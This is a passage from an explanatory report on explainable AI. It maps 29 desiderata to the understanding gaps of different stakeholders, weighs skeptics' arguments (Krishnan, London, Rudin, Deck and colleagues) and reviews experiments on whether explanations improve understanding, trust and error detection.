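| Trust | User, executives: where the system tends to fail | Predicting | Partly meets; trust must also follow the evidence | Langer and colleagues (gap); own reading (effect) |
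| *Developers* | | | | |
| Accuracy | Developer: which training data cause errors | Explaining | Reveals | Langer and colleagues |
| Debugging | Developer: what lies behind a known error | Explaining, intervening | Partly meets; the repair takes further work | Lapuschkin and colleagues (gap); own reading (effect) |
| Performance | Developer: whether the data or people's use of the system causes poor results | Explaining | Reveals | Langer and colleagues |
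| Robustness | Developer: which situations would make the system fail | Predicting | Reveals | Langer and colleagues |
| Transferability | Developer: whether the model will fail in a new setting | Predicting | Reveals | Own reading |
| Verification | Developer: whether outputs depend on suitable inputs | Assessing | Meets | Langer and colleagues |
| *Affected parties and regulators* | | | | |
| Fairness | April: what led to her rejection; Sam: how the system treats groups | Assessing; for Sam also predicting | Reveals | Langer and colleagues (gap); Zhang and colleagues (effect) |
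| Informed consent | Patient or applicant: what she would be agreeing to | Assessing | Partly meets; she must also be free to refuse | Own reading |
| Morality | Regulator: whether the system follows ethical principles | Assessing | Reveals | Langer and colleagues |
| *Deployers* | | | | |
| Legal compliance | Executives: whether the system meets legal standards | Assessing | Reveals, except where the law requires the explanation itself | Langer and colleagues (gap); own reading (effect) |
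| *Deployers and regulators* | | | | |
| Acceptance | No gap necessary | None | Neither | Own reading |
| *Regulators* | | | | |
| Accountability | Investigator: how an error came about | Explaining | Partly meets; there may be nobody to blame | Langer and colleagues (gap); Baum and colleagues (effect) |
| Responsibility | Manager: the reasons behind a recommendation | Assessing | Partly meets; she also needs power and self-control | Baum and colleagues (gap); Sterz and colleagues (effect) |
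| Transparency | Regulator: how the system reaches its outputs | Explaining | Meets | Own reading |
| Trustworthiness | Regulator: whether the system is lawful, ethical and robust | Assessing | Reveals | Own reading |
| *Everyone* | | | | |
| Security | Any stakeholder: how an attacker could make the system fail | Predicting | Reveals, possibly to attackers too | Own reading |

### Recurring gaps and rows without one

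The most common gap is not knowing what led to an output or an error. It appears in nine rows: autonomy, accuracy, debugging, performance, verification, fairness, accountability, responsibility and transparency. In seven more rows (effectiveness, efficiency, safety, trust, robustness, transferability and security), the gap is not knowing when or how the system will fail. These counts are approximate, because eleven of the 29 rows are entirely this report's own readings, and other readers might group them differently.

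Some gaps in understanding extend beyond the system. Executives could know exactly how their system ranks people and still not know whether it is legal, moral or trustworthy. For privacy, the gap can include what a company may do with the user's data. For science, the most important missing knowledge is often about the world outside the model.

Gaining understanding fully meets only five desiderata. As one might expect, four of them (education, science, transparency and verification) are forms of knowledge or close to it, but the fifth, autonomy, is not. For eleven others, understanding only reveals a problem that someone else may have to fix. For the ten that it partly meets, people also need things such as a working control, the freedom to refuse or enough authority to overrule the system.

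Three of the desiderata, confidence, satisfaction and acceptance, need not involve a gap in understanding. A manager can be confident in a system she doesn't understand, and satisfied with it because it saves her time. Her colleagues may understand it very well and still refuse to accept it because they expect it to replace them.

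## The view that explanation is often the wrong remedy

Some philosophers doubt that people need an explanation even to find a problem with an AI system. In *Against Interpretability* (2020), Maya Krishnan argues that people usually want interpretability as a means to something else, such as justified decisions or a system that doesn't discriminate. If they call the lack of interpretability the problem, they have already chosen one solution and may never consider the others.

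Sam's audit supports her view. He could tell that the system fails his standard just by counting invitations, so he has epistemic satisfaction without knowing how the ranking works. An explanation would not have made his count more accurate.

Langer and colleagues can accept most of this. They already grant that explanatory information can contribute to the substantial side of only some desiderata, and that with ethical principles it can at most reveal faults for somebody to correct. They claim that it can contribute to the epistemic side of every desideratum, but that doesn't make it the easiest or most reliable way to find out whether a desideratum is met. A company could accept their model and still give Sam a spreadsheet instead of an explanation tool.

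Testing and explaining also overlap more than the dispute suggests. Suppose Sam takes the applications of the 230 older people who missed the test cutoff, raises only their test scores, and resubmits them. Many now rank high enough for an interview. He has learned that the score matters only by feeding inputs to the system and watching the outputs. This counts as an explainability approach under Langer and colleagues' broad definition, because it gives him information that helps him understand the system. Krishnan's argument is therefore stronger against demanding a particular kind of tool than against wanting to understand the system.

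### The reasoning behind a supposed panacea

Renftle, Trittenbach and colleagues (2024), in *What do algorithms explain?*, complain that explanation algorithms have become a "supposed panacea" for virtually every concern about machine learning. They blame a pattern of reasoning that they find implicit in many papers. An author points out that a model lacks some capability, such as explainability, then presents an algorithm that supplies it, and assumes that the resulting explanation will help achieve a goal such as trust. For trust, they reconstruct the reasoning in three steps:

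1. If a model is explainable to its users, they can justify the decisions they base on its predictions.
2. Other people trust the model if this justification convinces them.
3. The justification works by explaining the model to these people, so it becomes explainable to them too, and they come to trust it.

These steps don't ensure that the justification will convince anyone. Even if the hiring manager explains the ranking perfectly and April fully understands it, she might conclude that a strict time limit is a bad way to choose employees. Trust also doesn't require an explanation. April might trust the system because of the reputation of the people who promote it, or because it has performed well.

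Renftle and colleagues admit that nobody has explicitly proposed this scheme, so some of the authors they have in mind might reject it. Langer and colleagues avoid its worst fault, because in their model an explanation can fail at any step.

To show what the algorithms can do, Renftle and colleagues imagine Alice, whose e-mail program has marked a message as spam. They list seven questions she might ask, including why the filter classified this message as spam, how the filter works and what spam is in general. They conclude that, of the seven, current algorithms address only how the filter distinguishes spam from other mail. More exactly, the algorithms try to represent a complicated model as a simple function of attributes people can interpret.

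This involves approximation and translation. A simpler function will usually match the filter less closely, so someone has to decide how much accuracy to give up for simplicity. Translation is needed when the filter uses quantities that mean nothing to Alice. For example, it might use a number computed from the whole message, and an algorithm might find that this number tends to be high when the word "money" appears. If the number doesn't correspond to anything people have a word for, it can't be translated.

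The claim that Alice can't learn from the algorithms why her message went to spam depends on a demanding reading of "why", in which a full answer includes how the developers trained the filter. Most people would accept "because it mentions money three times". But Renftle and colleagues are right that a simple description of a filter is far from enough to establish trust or fairness, and that anyone who promises these has to supply the rest of the argument.

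### When a record of success is enough

Alex John London's *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) defends the use of opaque systems by comparing them with medicines. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they prescribe lithium as a mood stabilizer although its mechanism is still uncertain. They justify these prescriptions with evidence that patients do better with the drug. Because medical theories about mechanisms have often turned out to be wrong, London puts more weight on careful tests of a system's accuracy than on an account of how it reaches its results.

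Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma gave a more general version of this argument in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021). They argue that a doctor can be justified in believing a system's output if a reliable process produced it, even if she can't see inside the process. Her evidence of reliability can include validation of the system, checks that small changes don't upset its results, its history of success and failure, and expert knowledge. They add that a justified belief in a diagnosis doesn't settle what the doctor should do next.

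People may have little choice but to rely on such evidence for the largest models. Sarkar warns in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?* that we may not be able to expect an explanation for every prediction they make. He finds this less troubling than it sounds, because a model can be useful even when both it and its explanation are incorrect.

The main weakness of the argument is that a test supports conclusions only about cases like those it included. Suppose a system makes 100 errors on 2,000 scans, an error rate of 5%. Only 40 of the scans came from an older type of scanner, and the system got 20 of them wrong. A hospital that has only the older scanners should expect an error rate closer to 50%. Separating the results by scanner would reveal this without any explanation, but somebody has to think of doing so. An explanation that showed the system responding to the graininess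 of an image might prompt someone to check, much as the pixel map led researchers to the source tags on the horse pictures.

The pneumonia model that Lipton discussed is a harder case. It would have passed any test on the hospitals' old records, because patients with asthma really had died less often. A trial like those used for new medicines, in which the model decided who received urgent care, would have exposed the error, but some patients with asthma might have died in it. Reading the model revealed the problem before anyone was at risk.

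A drug's composition also stays the same, whereas a company may retrain its ranking system every few months, or the applicants may change. Sam's report of equal rates was correct until the coaching program for older applicants closed. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote considers opacity in healthcare a problem insofar as it may undermine efforts to make sure that a model generalizes and to get good decisions from clinicians and machines together. A hospital can then ask whether explanation, evidence of reliability or a simpler model serves these purposes best.

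Evidence of reliability helps a person much less when they want to contest a single decision. Suppose tests show that the hiring system ranks 95% of applicants correctly. April still can't tell whether she is among the other 5%. If software recorded her parental leave as unemployment, she needs to know about that entry to challenge it, and she can't learn about it from an overall accuracy rate.

A skeptic could answer that April needs a fresh review by someone who hasn't seen the ranking. This would correct the mistake in her case even if nobody found out how it arose. But the company would have to either offer such a review to every rejected applicant or ask April for grounds for one, which she doesn't have. The software would also go on misreading other people's leave.

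Reliability doesn't ensure that someone can be held responsible either. In the case Baum and colleagues describe, better evidence that the system is reliable makes it harder to blame the manager for discrimination he couldn't detect.

### Seven claims about fairness

Claims about fairness have received the most thorough criticism. For *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI*, Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues (2023) searched for papers since 2016 that claim a relationship between explainable AI and fairness. They narrowed 1,003 records to 122 papers, then added papers that these cited or that cited them, for a total of 175. They grouped the claims into seven types. In the table, "formal" fairness means a mathematical standard such as Sam's.

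| Claim: explainable AI... | Main objections |
|---|---|
| Helps achieve fairness in general | It doesn't specify which kind of fairness, for whom or how |
| Lets people report on formal fairness | The weight on a sensitive input is a poor guide to group outcomes, and companies can manipulate explanations |
| Lets people find sources of formal unfairness | The analysis relies on unstated assumptions about what counts as discrimination |
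| Lets people reduce formal unfairness | Removing group differences from a model can make bias worse |
| Informs people's judgment of fairness | Its value to auditors and affected parties is disputed, and explanations can mislead |
| Makes people perceive a system as fairer | They may see it as fair when it isn't |
| Lets people apply their own ideas of fairness | Common methods may not give them the relevant information |

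Deck and colleagues conclude that the claims are often vague, often lack a moral argument for the kind of fairness they pursue, and often promise more than the methods can deliver. This is a qualitative judgment about arguments, so it doesn't show how many of the 175 papers had explanations that failed.

The claims that explanation is necessary or sufficient for fairness are the vaguest and the easiest to refute. Statistics such as Sam's can show that a system meets a formal standard of fairness when nobody has explained it, so explanation isn't necessary. It isn't sufficient either. Brookings' *Explainability won't save AI*, by Jessica Newman, mentions the simple algorithm that assigned exam grades to students in England. It gave weight to each school's past results, which favored rich schools. When the students learned this, they protested in cities around the country.

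The claim about reporting on fairness is more specific, and the hiring example shows why it fails. The original system doesn't receive anyone's age, so age has no weight as an input, yet the rates are 30% and 18%. Suppose the company keeps the cutoff but adds age as an input, and the new system invites 260 of the 900 younger applicants who reach the cutoff and 130 of the 270 older ones. Both groups now have a rate of 26%, although a feature-attribution chart would probably show age counting heavily. As Deck and colleagues point out, a low weight on a sensitive input is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for equal rates. It isn't necessary here because the groups differ in how often they reach the cutoff, and it isn't sufficient because other inputs can carry the same information as age.

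Using such charts to repair a system can cause harm for a related reason. Deck and colleagues give the example of hate speech, whose wording depends on which group it targets. If developers make a detector ignore these differences, it may learn the patterns that work for the majority and miss abuse of smaller groups.

Supporters of explainable AI often overlook the work between finding bias and removing it. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI): from inherent explainability to large language models* (2025) says that explainability methods can help to uncover bias and thus ensure fair decisions, but ensuring fair decisions also requires changing the system. *Explainable AI is Responsible AI* (2023) says it is clear that explainable AI "strongly supports" fairness, but one of its examples is more persuasive than this general claim. Researchers studied models that predict whether juveniles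 convicted of a crime will offend again, and an explanation method showed that the models relied largely on static variables, meaning facts about a person that don't change. Counting outcomes would not have revealed this reliance, and many people would object to it whatever the count showed.

The example is about the fairness of a process, where the skeptics' case is weaker. If people agree on which inputs a decision may use, information about what the model uses can show whether it stays within those limits. *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations* (2025) likewise accepts that explainable AI can in principle help uncover direct discrimination, but argues that other aspects of fairness, such as who holds power, how the designers framed the problem and where the data came from, are completely beyond what it can address. Deck and colleagues similarly argue that explanation may sometimes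 help to suppress bias, but that a fair procedure also has to let people correct mistakes, and for that they may need a way to appeal.

April's explanation may also be false. Deck and colleagues cite a formal result that a person who receives a single explanation from a remote system can't detect whether the provider has manipulated it. They also cite an experimental study of providers' incentives to choose the explanation least likely to reveal unfairness. Even an honest provider may treat people unequally, because explanations can be less faithful for some groups than for others. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* argues that earlier surveys neglected this kind of unfairness by treating explanation only as a way to diagnose biased outcomes. So April's need for reasons is a good argument for explanation only if somebody can check the reasons she gets.

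### Trust and trustworthiness

Three authors of the 2021 catalogue of 29 desiderata also helped write one of the main criticisms of the claim about trust. Kästner, Langer and colleagues (2021), in *On the Relation of Trust and Explainability*, call it the explainability-trust hypothesis: explainability is a suitable means of making a stakeholder trust a system. They find it throughout the literature, although the evidence from user studies is mixed, and they give three reasons why an explanation might not raise trust:

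- The person already trusts the system completely.
- The explanation reveals a problem with the system.
- The person can't understand the explanation or can't use it to evaluate the system.

How much these failures matter depends on why someone wanted people to trust the system. A company may just want more people to use its product, while legislators are more likely to want people to trust trustworthy systems.

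Kästner and colleagues therefore recommend aiming for trustworthiness, which is a property of the system, rather than trust, which is a person's attitude. They define a system as trustworthy to a stakeholder in a context if and only if it works properly in that context and the stakeholder would be justified in believing so if she came to believe it. They leave "works properly" vague on purpose, but for a hiring system it includes being fair, even if nobody wrote that into the requirements.

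People can trust an untrustworthy system or distrust a trustworthy one. A judge might trust a racist system for assessing defendants, and an elderly driver might distrust a navigation system that he knows to be reliable. Kästner and colleagues give three reasons for prioritizing trustworthiness over trust. Designers have more control over how a system works than over users' attitudes, which also depend on advertising and friends' opinions. A trustworthy system that nobody trusts will usually do less harm than an untrustworthy one. And people who learn from experience that a system works may come to trust it anyway, while an oversold system will disappoint them.

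Explanation still matters for the second half of the definition. A new system for detecting cancer might be trustworthy to the engineer who understands it but not to an oncologist who knows nothing about it. An accurate explanation could give the oncologist justification for believing that the system works. Kästner and colleagues present this as a claim about what would justify a belief, which no study of people's feelings could refute.

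But the oncologist could also read the results of a good clinical trial. He would then have reasons of his own to believe the system works, so the definition seems to allow trustworthiness without any explanation of the model. Kästner and colleagues say that understanding will "often" help, which is consistent with this. Explanation matters more to him in cases the trial didn't cover, such as a patient unlike any of its participants.

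Ferrario and Loi (2022), in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, offer another defense of the link with trust. They start from the idea that trusting something means not monitoring it, and connect the justification of a system's trustworthiness with the need to monitor it in use. An explanation would contribute to trust in this sense if it gave the hiring manager good reason to check fewer rankings. If she has to read an explanation of every ranking, she is monitoring the system. IZEW, an ethics center at the University of Tübingen, similarly argues that transparency reduces the need for trust, because people need trust only where they are uncertain. A company that promises both more transparency and more trust may be making conflicting promises.

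### Replacing the model

Cynthia Rudin agrees with the critics about post-hoc explanation but draws a different conclusion. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) argues that a simpler model standing in for an opaque one can't be completely faithful to it, because then it would be the same as the original and nobody would need the original. A stand-in that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%. For 40 rejected applicants, that would mean about four explanations that don't fit the system's decisions, and neither April nor the manager could tell which four.

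Her remedy is to use a model that people can read in the first place. One of her examples concerns COMPAS, a proprietary system that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. She compares it with a list of three rules that is about as accurate:

- Predict an arrest if the person is a man aged 18 to 20.
- Otherwise, predict one if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offenses.
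- Otherwise, predict one if the person has more than three prior offenses.

For everyone else, the list predicts no arrest. A defendant can check every input, and anyone can see that the first rule treats 19-year-old men and women differently. People can then argue about whether a court should do that.

Rudin thinks that developers with enough time and skill could build such models in most areas. If she is right, a company that deploys an opaque system in a high-stakes setting has to explain why it didn't try. Newman also suggests that it may be better to do without deep learning for some high-stakes decisions. However, *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations* accepts that accurate interpretable models may be feasible but holds that a complete explanation of one would usually still be beyond human understanding. A model with 3,000 rules, for example, would be much harder to follow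 than one with three. A simple model can also be unfair even when people can see how it works, as the exam grades in England showed.

Rudin is also skeptical only of post-hoc explanation. She wants people to understand the model better than post-hoc methods allow. Unlike Krishnan's and London's arguments, hers therefore supports Langer and colleagues' view that understanding is important.

### Where testing is enough and where it isn't

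These arguments are stronger for some desiderata than for others. The table groups the 29 desiderata by how well testing, or some other direct remedy, could replace an explanation of the model. The grouping is rough, and several desiderata could move if the context changed.

| How far the skeptics are right | Desiderata |
|---|---|
| Mostly: people can measure the result or use a more direct remedy | Acceptance, accuracy, confidence, effectiveness, efficiency, informed consent, performance, privacy, satisfaction, usability, usefulness |
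| Partly: tests do much of the work, but explanation can reveal what they miss | Fairness, legal compliance, morality, robustness, safety, security, transferability, trust, trustworthiness |
| Mostly not: people need to know how or why the system behaves as it does | Accountability, autonomy, controllability, debugging, education, responsibility, science, transparency, verification |

Accuracy is in the first row because developers can measure it on test cases. To raise it, they may have to find the cause of the errors, which is debugging. For acceptance, the company can ask its staff what they object to. Informed consent is there because error rates help people decide more than details of the model do. *Unifying VXAI* (2025) treats acceptance, fairness and trustworthiness as goals that people pursue through explainable AI rather than as properties of an explanation, which fits the skeptics'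 point that people may be able to reach them in other ways.

In the second row, the skeptics are right about any part of a desideratum that we can state as a measurable standard and test under the conditions of use, such as Sam's equal rates or a limit on how often a diagnostic system may miss a tumor. Their case is weaker when nobody knows which conditions to test, or when a law or moral rule forbids certain reasons for a decision as well as certain results.

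Debugging is the clearest case in the third row, and engineers seem to agree. Newman describes a 2020 study of 20 organizations that used explainable AI. Most of the deployments served the organizations' own engineers, who used explanations as "sanity checks" and to find spurious correlations. The organizations had much more trouble giving explanations to end users, partly because of privacy risks.

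The other items in the row mostly concern people who have to act on a particular output or answer for it, such as a manager who disagrees with one ranking. She can't tell from the system's success with a thousand other applicants whether this one is an exception.

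## What experiments show about explanation, understanding and satisfaction

Part of the disagreement about explanation is over whether explanations improve people's understanding and whether better understanding then satisfies a desideratum. Both are factual questions. Many experiments address one of them, but very few address both.

### What would count as proof

Suppose a company tosses a coin to decide whether each of 100 hiring managers gets explanations. All the managers then take two tests. In the first, they predict whether the system will recommend each of ten new applicants, which measures one kind of understanding. In the second, they look for 20 bad rankings hidden among good ones, which measures how effectively they use the system.

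| Average result | Without explanations | With explanations | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs predicted correctly, out of 10 | 5 | 7 | 2 |
| Bad rankings caught, out of 20 | 8 | 12 | 4 |

Suppose also that, within each group, managers who predict one more output correctly catch 1.5 more bad rankings on average. Researchers can then divide the improvement of four into two parts:

total effect = direct effect + (effect of explanation on understanding × effect of understanding on satisfaction)

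4 = 1 + (2 × 1.5)

This is called mediation. Better understanding accounts for three of the four extra catches. The fourth is the direct effect, which might arise because managers slow down when they have an explanation to read.

The coin toss makes the differences of two and four trustworthy, apart from chance, but not the 1.5, because nobody assigned the managers their level of understanding. Careful managers may do well on both tests because they are careful, and the scores would look the same as if understanding had helped them. If carefulness accounts for the whole association, understanding has no effect on catching bad rankings, and the correct sum is 4 = 4 + (2 × 0).

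To establish the second link, researchers would have to vary understanding itself, for example by training a random half of the managers until they could predict the system. Even this would be imperfect, because the training might also make those managers more alert.

The two parts can also have opposite signs. If understanding led to three more catches but long explanations tired the managers and made them miss three others, the total effect would be zero. A researcher who measured only the total would conclude that explanations do nothing.

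Researchers have several ways to test understanding. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes two of them. In forward simulation, people predict an output from an input and an explanation. In counterfactual simulation, they see one output explained and predict what the model will do when the input changes, which is closer to what April needs before she applies again. In *Conversational Explanations* (2025), participants instead choose the most accurate of three models, which tests whether they can assess a system.

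The choice of comparison also matters. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reveals an AI's prediction and its explanation in separate stages, so that researchers don't mistake an effect of the prediction for an effect of the explanation. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) measures how people's accuracy changes when they can see a language model's explanation of its own answers. A drop in accuracy means that the explanation misled them.

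### Whether explanations improve understanding

Two older studies gave modest grounds for optimism. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) had 3,800 participants use a model to estimate apartment prices in a series of experiments. The versions of the model gave the same predictions but differed in how many inputs they used and whether participants could see the calculation. Participants who could see the calculation of a model with few inputs were better at predicting its output. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Ahmed Alqaraawi and colleagues (2020) tested maps that highlight the parts of a picture that most influenced a classifier. The maps helped people notice some of the features the classifier responded to, but the classifier remained largely unpredictable to them.

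More recent work helps clarify when such highlighting fails. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed 200 people jagged curves and asked them to predict whether an AI would put each curve in Class A or Class B. The answer depended on one short stretch, where a peak meant A and a valley meant B. Because the rest of the curve had random peaks and valleys of similar size, people needed a colored heatmap to show them where to look.

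In place of a real AI, the researchers used a rule they had written themselves, so they knew exactly what a correct explanation was and could make it worse by a chosen amount. In four groups, the highlighted region overlapped the true one by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. Each participant practiced on 20 curves, learning the right answer after each, and then predicted 20 more without feedback. Afterward, they described the pattern they thought the AI used.

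| Overlap with the true region | Average correct predictions | Participants who named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would give 50%. The difference between the top two groups may be due to chance, but chance does not easily explain the drop in accuracy at 70% overlap. Reducing the overlap further, to 55%, made no meaningful difference. With the correct heatmaps, some people learned to predict very well while others stayed close to guessing, a spread the averages don't show. In the bottom two groups, nobody got more than 75% right.

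An engineer could make an explanation method more faithful, raising its score on this measure from 55% to 70%, and the people reading the explanations might be no better off. Even with perfect heatmaps, only 14 of 51 people named the peaks and valleys (last column), and some who predicted accurately described the wrong pattern. People can therefore predict what a system will do without being able to explain it, as Speith and colleagues' separate ability clusters would suggest. Every participant received some kind of heatmap, so the experiment doesn't show how much better a correct one is than none.

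People can also understand what an explanation contains and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, interviewed nine people about three explanations of a model's decision on a credit card limit. The participants generally interpreted the contents of the explanations correctly, but when asked about something the explanations didn't cover, they often made up a plausible answer without noticing. Some took the shape of a curve showing how the score would change with one input as evidence of how important that input was.

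April could easily do this with a feature-attribution chart. If it shows that her test result counted against her, she may conclude that a higher score would get her an interview, even though the chart doesn't show what would change the decision.

Neither a dashboard with more information nor a chatbot that answered questions with further explanations reliably corrected these mistakes. Xuan and colleagues therefore built a chatbot that first tells people what an explanation cannot show, then offers another that can answer their question. In an online study with 316 participants, it made people significantly better at recognizing conclusions that an explanation didn't support. Although this result comes from the tool's own designers, it suggests that a company should label its existing charts with what they leave out before buying more.

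The format of an explanation also matters, but not consistently. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), people making loan decisions reported understanding the AI's information less well with counterfactual explanations than with no explanation. In *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025), people who could interact with counterfactual explanations reported substantially more understanding than those who received static explanations. The results may differ because of the interactivity, or because the studies used different tasks and comparison groups.

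Sokol and Vogt (2024), in *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?*, found many such contradictions in the literature and attributed them partly to small differences in how researchers set up their studies. People sometimes misunderstand even models that they can read directly. For example, some readers of a decision tree assume that the input at the top must be the most important.

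### Feeling that one understands

Both of those 2025 results on counterfactuals rely on people's reports of their own understanding. Such reports are a poor guide because of what Rozenblit and Keil, studying everyday objects in 2002, called the illusion of explanatory depth. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes a later test of the same idea with AI, by Michael Chromik and colleagues. After seeing explanations that seemed understandable, users felt that they understood the model, but they did badly at predicting its decisions in new cases.

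In the curve experiment, Baer and colleagues also asked participants to rate the explanations, including how well they felt they understood. The ratings correlated with accurate prediction only in the group whose heatmaps were fully correct. If this holds more widely, a company can learn something from asking April how clear its feedback was only when the feedback is faithful, and it can't find out from a survey whether the feedback is faithful.

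An explanation may also change what people do even when it gives them no information. Sokol and Vogt recall an experiment in which someone asked to go ahead of others at a copying machine. When the request was small, people agreed about as often if the reason was empty ("because I have to make copies") as if it was a real one. A manager who accepts a ranking because it comes with reasons, whatever they are, would be acting in much the same way. If researchers test her understanding, her score would not rise, so this would count as a direct effect in the mediation formula. If they only ask her whether she understands, she may say yes, and the effect will appear to go through understanding.

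### Trust, and explanations written by a language model

Early research suggested that the amount of information people receive affects their trust. In *How Much Information?*, René Kizilcec (2016) studied 103 students in an online course. Other students had graded their essays, and an algorithm had then adjusted the grades. Students who got a lower grade than they expected trusted the process less, unless they received an explanation of the adjustment. Adding more detailed data to the explanation removed this benefit. Students who got the grade they expected trusted the process about equally, however much they were told.

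Explainability and trust are only weakly correlated on average. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined the results of 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.19, so explainability accounts for about 4% of the variation in trust. Trust also has other causes. Atf and Lewis mention a project in Vienna in which people trusted a carbon footprint calculator largely because researchers had built it, and a detailed breakdown of the calculation made little difference.

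Atf and Lewis estimate that about 78% of the variation among the 90 results reflects real differences between the studies, so the correlation in any one setting may be far from the average of 0.19. Their analysis doesn't include understanding, so it can't show how explanations affect trust when they do.

In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) had the language model GPT-5.6 Sol write plain-language texts to accompany seven explanatory charts on subjects such as credit risk, heart attacks and defects in circuit boards. Each of 128 participants rated all seven charts twice, once with the text and once without, in random order. They rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that they understood how the model being explained worked and that they trusted its prediction.

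The text raised average understanding from 3.61 to 3.96 and average trust from 3.76 to 4.01. Truss and colleagues then divided the gain in trust as in the formula above:

0.255 = 0.016 + (0.351 × 0.682)

Rated understanding mediates about 94% of the gain in trust, and the direct effect is too small to distinguish from zero. An earlier run with 63 other people and texts by the older GPT-4o gave a similar result. These results appear to match what Langer and colleagues' 2021 model predicts.

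Participants rated their understanding and their trust one after the other, so anyone whom the text put in a favorable mood would probably rate both higher. Nobody tested whether participants could predict a model's behavior or find its errors. Truss and colleagues acknowledge that the text may have produced either real understanding or an illusion of it, and that they did not vary understanding independently.

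The text also went beyond interpreting the charts, because GPT-5.6 Sol had been instructed to include any accuracy improvements reported in the original studies. Participants in the circuit board scenario therefore read that such heatmaps had raised inspectors' accuracy, averaged over faulty and faultless boards, from 88.6% to 96.3%. That is a good reason to trust the system more, but a person can accept it without understanding how the system works. Rated understanding rose most in this scenario, by 0.53 points.

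The participants also differed from April in that about 59% said they used explainability tools at least weekly. Those with less experience of such tools gained more from the text, so applicants like April might gain more than the average participant. The study can't show whether they would gain understanding or only confidence.

Finally, a rise in average trust doesn't show that the trust is *appropriate*, as the 2021 table requires, because the text might have raised trust in wrong predictions as much as in right ones. To test this, researchers would have to include wrong predictions and see whether people trusted them less.

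### Catching errors and doing the job better

The apartment experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues included wrong predictions. Seeing the model's calculation helped participants predict what a simple model would do, but it made them less able to notice and correct the model's large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to deal with. Participants also didn't follow the model more closely when it was clear and simple.

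One possible reason is that predicting a model's output is different from knowing when it is wrong. In *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Zana Buçinca and colleagues that questioned how well prediction tests predict success in real tasks. A manager who has to overrule bad rankings mainly needs to recognize when a ranking is uncertain or likely to be wrong, and testing only whether she can reproduce the system's outputs doesn't measure this. Liao and colleagues suggest testing directly whether people can tell from an explanation that a prediction is uncertain.

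An explanation can also make a wrong answer more persuasive. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), human raters worked with various kinds of help from an AI. When the AI was wrong, raters who saw its evidence, reasoning and judgments together did significantly worse than raters who worked alone. The estimated effect would lower a rater's accuracy on such cases from 60% alone to about 41% with this help. Raters who saw only the AI's overall judgment did not do significantly worse than those working alone. The added reasoning may therefore be responsible, but this comparison doesn't prove it, because a significant result for one group and a nonsignificant one for another don't prove that the groups differ.

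Explanations have also clearly helped in some experiments. In the study described in the circuit-board text, heatmaps raised the share of defects that inspectors found from 82% to 93%, and the inspectors worked just as fast. Truss and colleagues note that it is among the few studies to test explanations with experts on real tasks, and that it found improvements in medical imaging too. The inspectors knew what a faulty component looked like, so they could check the highlighted spot themselves. They may have done better without understanding the model at all, since a heatmap also shows where to check. Whether they understood the model hardly matters to a factory that wants fewer defects, but it matters a lot for the theory, because a heatmap that helped without improving anyone's understanding would have a direct effect.

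*A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes a study in which people working with an AI outperformed the AI alone, but explanations gave no significant improvement over just showing how confident the AI was.

### Acceptance that falls as people learn more

Langer and other colleagues had found in 2018 that applicants who received more information about an automated selection procedure saw it as more transparent but accepted it less. If greater transparency tends to increase acceptance, as those who put their hopes in explanation assume, then something else in the information must have lowered acceptance by more than the transparency raised it.

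April might react the same way. If the company tells her only that software helps with its hiring, she may imagine something harmless. If it also tells her that the software ranks people partly on a timed test, she knows more about the procedure and has something to object to. An executive would call the explanation a failure if he measured only acceptance, but a success if he measured only perceived transparency. Neither measure would tell him how well April understood the procedure, because both capture her feelings about it.

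### Judging whether a system is fair

For fairness, a set of interviews comes closest to testing the whole route from explanation through understanding to satisfaction. *On the Impact of Explanations on Understanding of Algorithmic Decision-Making* examined an Austrian system designed to sort job-seekers by their chances of finding work. The researchers explained the system to 30 people, including some job-seekers and employment staff, through text, conversation or an interactive chart. The participants then estimated the chances of several invented job-seekers, explained in their own words how the system would classify one of them, and said whether they thought its decisions were fair.

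All 30 participants could give at least a basic judgment, but those who had trouble understanding the system gave much thinner reasons. One car mechanic, who had read the explanation as text and found it hard to follow, called a classification fair because it matched his own opinion. Another, who had discussed the explanation with a researcher, argued that the system had rated a man's chances too low and that the employee should have corrected it.

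This fits the claim that understanding gives people epistemic satisfaction, meaning that they can assess whether a system is fair. But the researchers judged both the participants' understanding and the quality of their views on fairness from the same interviews. A talkative person is likely to seem better at both, and the people who received the explanation in conversation talked more. The study also had no group without an explanation, so some participants might have argued just as well from what they already knew about looking for work.

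### How many desiderata have a full test

A full test needs an explanation, a measure of understanding, a measure of the desideratum and some analysis connecting them. These studies come closest for four of the 29 desiderata:

| Desideratum | Measure of understanding | Measure of the desideratum | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | Self-rating | Self-rating | No test of real understanding, or of whether the trust was deserved |
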